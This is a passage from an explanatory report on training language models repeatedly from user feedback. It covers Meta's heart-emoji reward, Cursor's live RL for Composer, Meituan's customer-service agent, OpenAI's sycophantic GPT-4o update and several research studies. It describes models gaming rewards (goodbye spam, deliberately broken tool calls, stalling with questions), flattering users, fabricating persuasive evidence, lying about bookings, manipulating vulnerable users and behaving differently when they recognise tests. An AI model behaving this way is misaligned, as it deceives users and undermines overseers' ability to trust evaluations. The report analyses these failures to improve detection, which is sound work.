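In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), another team at Meta, came closer to comparing gentle training with hard training. They worked on the company's general assistant, where users react to about one response in a thousand with a heart emoji. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

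| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training for hearts taught the model to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish by saying goodbye, then said goodbye again after every further message. Both versions trained on hearts also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

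Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, so the lower weight gained more hearts for each unit of helpfulness lost. It was less effective at limiting the model's use of "bye", which still rose by about 60% as much as it did at the higher weight. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at the higher weight, but the measurements suggest that the lower weight produced a milder form of it.

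The percentages also make the benefit look larger than it was. Per million responses, the highest weight produced about 280 more hearts and 20,800 more responses containing "bye". The gentler version produced about 97 more hearts, a barely statistically significant increase. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

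This experiment varied the weight of one reward, not how far the policy moves in each round. All three policies had the same KL penalty and training schedule, and the researchers don't compare how far each moved. The experiment still supports starting a new reward at a low weight, so that developers can see which habits it encourages before they become severe.

The team's method of screening releases needs more caution than they suggest. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted rate of hearts on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at r = 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave in A/B tests. They conclude that a developer could use the prediction to block releases that users would like less, alongside tests of helpfulness and safety. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes much of the random error that makes reward models score poorly on single pairs. But nobody had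 trained those ten models to raise the prediction. Once a policy trains on the prediction, the errors are no longer random, and a response that says "bye" for no reason can raise the average.

### New checkpoints every five hours

The coding company Cursor has updated its models much more often than Meta. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for updating Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns the users' behaviour into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant regression, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts the cycle again.

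The reward comes from what users do, such as whether they keep an edit in their code or send an annoyed follow-up, rather than from labelled comparisons of responses. This avoids paying raters and tests the model on real work. However, engineers have to decide how to convert each kind of behaviour into a number, and mistakes in that conversion replace mistakes in a learned reward model.

Cursor had tried the approach earlier on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and no suggestion scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected score of a suggestion is

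$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two shows that the share of requests with an accepted suggestion rose by only about 1%. Tab had mostly learned when to stay silent, which was exactly what its developers wanted.

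Composer's training works the same way on longer tasks. The main argument for the five-hour cycle is that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent sessions. Old data would make a noisy signal harder to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues think it would also make overoptimisation more likely. Besides learning from live sessions, Composer is trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate Cursor sessions (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

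An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three moved in the right direction, but the post gives no group sizes or margins of error. The results also probably don't describe a single five-hour update, because its effect would usually be too small for an A/B test to detect. At this pace, offline tests have to catch a bad checkpoint before release, and live comparisons can only measure the combined effect of many updates.

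### Two exploits in live training

Composer learned to exploit its reward at least twice. Coding agents call tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Because broken calls never received a negative reward, Composer began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A small example shows why broken calls were advantageous. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on some task. A real attempt has an expected score of −0.4. A broken call gets the example thrown away, which is much like scoring it 0, so the broken call is better. The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. They don't explain how they noticed the problem.

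The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question first. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The team saw this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

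In both cases Composer learned to avoid being judged, much as Tab had learned to make no suggestion when it was unsure. Tab's behavior suited users because programmers lose little when a suggestion is missing, but an agent that won't do the job is useless to them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users complain when a model doesn't help them. They describe each exploit as a bug report for the training system. They are partly right, since falling edit rates are easier to notice in a real product than in a simulator where the score goes up. However, user annoyance alone did not stop either exploit. People whose task ended in a broken tool call were presumably unhappy, but the data pipeline discarded those examples before their reaction could affect training.

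Small, frequent updates didn't prevent the exploits either. Each checkpoint stayed close to the one before, and the data was fresh, yet the policy kept moving in a direction the reward favoured. The decline is obvious in a chart of the edit rate over many checkpoints, but it could have continued for days if each checkpoint had been compared only with its predecessor. The short cycle was probably more useful for fixing the exploits, since a corrected reward could begin to affect the live model within hours.

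Cursor has kept using the method. In December 2026, its *Composer* product page listed Composer 2.5 as the current model and still described live training that delivers several improved checkpoints a day.

### A customer-service agent beside a fixed control

Meta and Cursor mostly compare a new model with their own previous one, which can hide slow drift. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for the delivery company Meituan's food-delivery business in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Meituan wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a cheaper 31-billion-parameter model of its own, which it updated five times. GPT-5.4 served other customers throughout the project, which gave Meituan a better reference point than its own previous model.

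CARE corrects an agent's mistakes without reinforcement learning from rewards. An outside AI model continuously inspects the agent's conversations, and a separate reviewer must confirm each mistake. If a tool or a company policy caused the mistake, staff fix that instead of retraining the model. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes a minimal correction. For instance, if the agent told a customer that the food was still being prepared when its data showed only that the courier hadn't picked it up, the correction removes the unsupported claim.

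In the next step, called self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. The teacher receives the diagnosis and the correction, while the model in training receives only the information the agent had at the time. The model in training writes a fresh response, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. Jiang and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning because they had no reward they could trust. Most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be angry about a late courier or cold food.

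The project therefore can't show how a policy exploits a reward model, but it is a useful test of monitoring over repeated updates. For each version, the table gives the share of 559 simulated cases it passed, the share in which the inspectors confirmed a mistake, and the difference between its live customer satisfaction and GPT-5.4's in the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed mistakes | Satisfaction gap |
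|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |

Using the same control in every period helps a great deal, because a holiday rush or a change in refund policy affects both groups. The repairs the team made to the surrounding software along the way also affected both.

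The first update shows why offline tests aren't enough. Confirmed mistakes fell by a third offline, but the satisfaction gap in live tests grew from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The wider gap may be chance, because the first gap has a standard error of about 2 points, based on the reported p-value, and the next test was shorter. But a team with only the offline results would have seen no sign of a problem.

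Ratings were so scarce that even the final result is uncertain. Version 5 scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.4, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. Jiang and colleagues rightly call this parity. The fall in confirmed mistakes, from about 36 cases to 11, is clearer. However, the same inspection procedure, applied to different conversations, also found the mistakes used in training. Version 5 may therefore have partly learned what the inspectors object to, which GPT-5.4 had no chance to do.

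A new version can replace the old one only if the average of its two offline scores is at least as high as the old version's, an online comparison supports it and a person approves. A version can easily pass the offline check by luck. Version 4 beat version 3 by 0.11 points on the combined score, barely more than the effect of a single test case. The simulated cases also cover only the current company policies, so they don't test whether the model has forgotten how to follow other instructions. The researchers plan to test that later.

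The team also tried other ways of learning from the same corrections, and the results show that training on a small dataset can still change a model's behavior a lot. The last round used only 280 corrected decisions. Training version 4 to copy the corrections directly made it produce tool calls without stopping, and the team abandoned that model after one test case. Training version 4 with DPO to prefer each correction to the original mistake produced an agent that handed customers to a human in its first reply. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, down from 95.2%. Yet the inspectors confirmed mistakes in only 1.9% of its conversations, slightly fewer than for the version Meituan released, because an agent that hands off every customer has very few chances to make a mistake.

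## When users approve of a worse model

An A/B test can measure precisely whether users like an update, but some faults make people like a model more. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had seemed to like in testing, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.

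Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI reported that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

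Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The change needed no retraining and quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, the company began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Some users therefore had the bad version for about five days, which is still a fast recovery for such a large product.

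### Why the model began to flatter

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, recent data and ChatGPT's memory of a person's earlier conversations, among other things. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

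Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the scores 0.4 points toward the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after all three. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the optimal policy favours the honest answer by about 400 to 1 after one change, and the flattering answer by about 7 to 1 after all three.

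OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then evaluates the combined model, so it had a chance to see such an effect, but none of its launch tests measured flattery.

The thumbs-up reward is the most obvious possible cause of the sycophancy, since user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but OpenAI did not blame it alone. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time to find out how much each contributed.

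### What each safeguard showed

| Safeguard | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of the model in use | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test | None |
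| Monitoring after release | Early use, user feedback, internal signals | Clear problem by Sunday |

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured the same kind of approval that the reward had trained the model to earn. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects like suicide and health. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work was part of the launch process yet.

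The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they didn't identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to follow its good metrics rather than the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

Suppose that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 28%. If a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a rollback is justified above a 1-in-21 chance, or about 5%, so 28% is far more than enough. A good A/B result wouldn't lower the 28% if users like flattering models as often as they like sound ones. The true rates are unknown, though, and if testers felt uneasy about nearly every model, their unease would be almost useless as a warning.

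Monitoring after release caught the problem that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI doesn't specify which signal was decisive, but after a release people can describe what bothers them, not just press a feedback button. The flattery was also conspicuous, which probably helped. A fault that few people encounter, or that nobody recognises as a fault, could have lasted beyond that weekend.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company gives no figure for how far the policy moved, so we can't tell whether a shorter round distance would have prevented the problem. But the episode is evidence that developers can badly misjudge how large an update will seem to users. Measuring average KL divergence wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake, because the average can hide a concentrated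 change.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an "alpha" phase in which some volunteers would try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

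A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, but not the goblin metaphors in later models, which nobody was counting either. The promise to take testers' impressions more seriously is at least as important as the new test, because testers can notice faults that nobody has measured before.

In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. But people may be satisfied with an answer, even in the long term, because they don't know it is wrong.

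### More convincing but no more correct

Experiments before the GPT-4o update had already shown that approval can rise without the answers improving. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

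The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who mostly checked programs with a few easy tests of their own.

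Then 35 readers and 10 student programmers judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The sample covered 250 questions for each task. Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
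|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance.

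Before training, evaluators could often catch the question-answering model's errors because it contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The coding model's wrong programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set.

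The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. An A/B test based on their approval would need only about 200 judgements per group to detect the 14-point "improvement".

Raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would require reading at roughly five times normal speed. Better-paid raters with more time would presumably make fewer mistakes, but many users check an assistant's answers even less carefully than these raters did. The programming reward was also easy to exploit because it ignored the harder tests. The Chatbot Arena result is more troubling because developers widely accept Arena votes as evidence of quality.

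These models are small and obsolete, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems. But the argument doesn't depend on the models' size. If raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, training on their approval can reward whichever is more persuasive. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can make the same mistakes as the raters.

### Manipulating only the users who approve

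An update can also leave nearly everyone's experience unchanged while harming a small group whose approval is easy to win. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated a developer who repeatedly trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations the users rated especially well or badly. They used KTO, which learns from ratings of single responses and doesn't need comparisons between pairs.

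They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received safety training and used four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Apparent success | To claim that the booking went through |
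| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant short-term experience | To play down the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the conversations about harmful habits. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from hints in their backgrounds, such as signs of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. It gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

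If the approval rate among the 2% of users who are susceptible rose from 50% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points. An A/B test with about 60,000 users per group would probably detect the rise and show it as an improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since models trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

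Reading conversations would be more effective, provided the developer chose the right ones. A random sample of 150 conversations about harmful habits has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2%. If conversations about harmful habits make up 1% of a service's traffic, the developer would have to read about 15,000 conversations from all traffic to have the same chance. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend building tests for this problem and inspecting suspicious outputs from the situations used in training.

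Their attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results, and some made it harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

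The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback was not realistic in every setting. The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also old and small by current standards. OpenAI's update later showed that a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can plausibly contribute to sycophancy. It did not show that a deployed model had singled out vulnerable people, though an aggregate A/B test would be poorly suited to detecting that.

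The experiment also complicates OpenAI's plan to offer more personalisation. A model that adapts to each user can be more helpful, but it can also develop a fault that appears only with certain users. Developers would then need to compare results between groups of users as well as between versions of the model.

### What people keep can act as a reward

Users might still influence training even if developers removed thumbs-up ratings from the reward. People post chatbot answers they like and put working code into public projects, and some of that text ends up in the training data for later models. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this selection works as a hidden reward.

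Their proof is short. Suppose a model writes N responses and people keep N₊ of them. Let R be 1 for a response that someone keeps and 0 for the rest. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, would change the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x_i) \;=\; \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x_i)\right]$$

The discarded responses add nothing to the sum. The bracketed term is the update from ordinary fine-tuning on the responses people kept, so the two methods push the model in the same direction. A developer who only meant to train on good examples from the web therefore also trains the model to produce whatever people tend to keep.

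If people are twice as likely to post a flattering answer as a plain one, and each new model exactly matches the text people posted from the previous one, the odds of flattery double every round. A model that flatters 5% of the time would do so about 63% of the time after five rounds. Real training sets also contain much other text, which would slow this down. But the developer can't reduce the hidden reward by adjusting a weight, and may not know which answers it reinforces.

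Corrêa and colleagues tested how much selection could improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at planning puzzles. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each of three types. Software kept only valid solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on the best ones so far. By the fifth round, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two types as it had at the start, and five times as many of the third.

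They repeated the experiment on one type of task, a block-stacking puzzle, without discarding anything. The number of solved puzzles rose from 52 to only 79, compared with 154 with selection, even though the final round without selection used about 11 times as many training examples. Most of the improvement clearly came from selection.

The experiment shows that selection can change a model a lot in a few rounds. It doesn't show which way real users would push the model, because a person deciding what to post is much less reliable than a program that checks puzzle solutions. Corrêa and colleagues warn that biases in the selection could accumulate and conflict with safety training. A rollback gives only partial protection, because people may already have posted answers from the withdrawn version.

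### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's remedy of adding a sycophancy test depends on the model behaving in the test as it does with users. That has become a less safe assumption. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

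Other developers' models can also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own audit comes closer. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

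*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents in tests and in production respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, whereas one would expect a model trying to look good to do better in the tests.

Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong also had the largest gaps between tests and production. So a model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than its awareness of being tested.

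A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line both mentioned a test and hinted at the test's purpose, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Its author calls the work very tentative.

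The greatest danger with repeated updates is that a new version recognises tests more often than the last. Suppose the old model flatters 10% of users and recognises 30% of tests, while the new one flatters 20% of users and recognises 96% of tests. If neither model flatters anyone when it recognises a test, the measured rates are 7% for the old model and 0.8% for the new one. The test would show a large improvement even though flattery of users had doubled. In the situations that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the error was in the opposite direction, and a developer might have rejected a good update. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and production to correct for such errors.

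### Checks that don't rely on approval

Users' reactions still reveal many faults, as when people chatted less with Meta's version 12. To catch faults that users like, a developer needs to judge responses by something other than the user's reaction. It can judge a sample of live conversations this way. Using live conversations also makes the model less likely to mistake the situation for a test or guess the wrong purpose.

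Software should check answers wherever it can. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct, using a reward that measured actual correctness instead of one that imitated human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem was what the reward measured, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably teach a model to mislead.

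A developer can test for flattery without an answer key by asking the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions. A model that agrees both times is probably telling people what they want to hear. Running the old and new versions on the same pairs would show whether an update made this worse. The developer should keep at least some of these tests out of training, since a model can learn to pass a particular test while still flattering people in other ways.

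Expert judgement needs time to be useful. For the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit, whereas experienced readers with three minutes often approved wrong answers. Checking every response this carefully would be too expensive, but a developer could afford to check a few hundred. When experts feel that something is off but can't explain it, the developer can delay the release and try to find a way to measure it. OpenAI did something like this with the goblins after a researcher noticed them.

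AI judges are cheaper, but they miss some of the same problems. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4o mini could identify open encouragement of harmful habits and extreme political agreement, but it was much less reliable at detecting when a model subtly steered someone away from a booking.

The best evidence of some faults comes after the conversation. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation will discover the problem by the time they reach the airport, so a question after the trip would be more informative than a rating during the chat. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same logic. Asking about satisfaction later works less well for detecting dependence or flattery, because a person who has come to rely on an assistant's praise may still be satisfied after a month. The developer would have to ask about something else,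 such as whether the person regrets a decision made on the assistant's advice.

Delayed evidence is also scarce. If 5% of people answer a survey after a month, a developer needs to contact 600,000 users in each group to get 30,000 replies, about enough to detect a rise in the complaint rate from 5% to 5.5%. A company that updates its model every week will have released about four more versions by then, so it would need a long-term holdout group to make the comparison.
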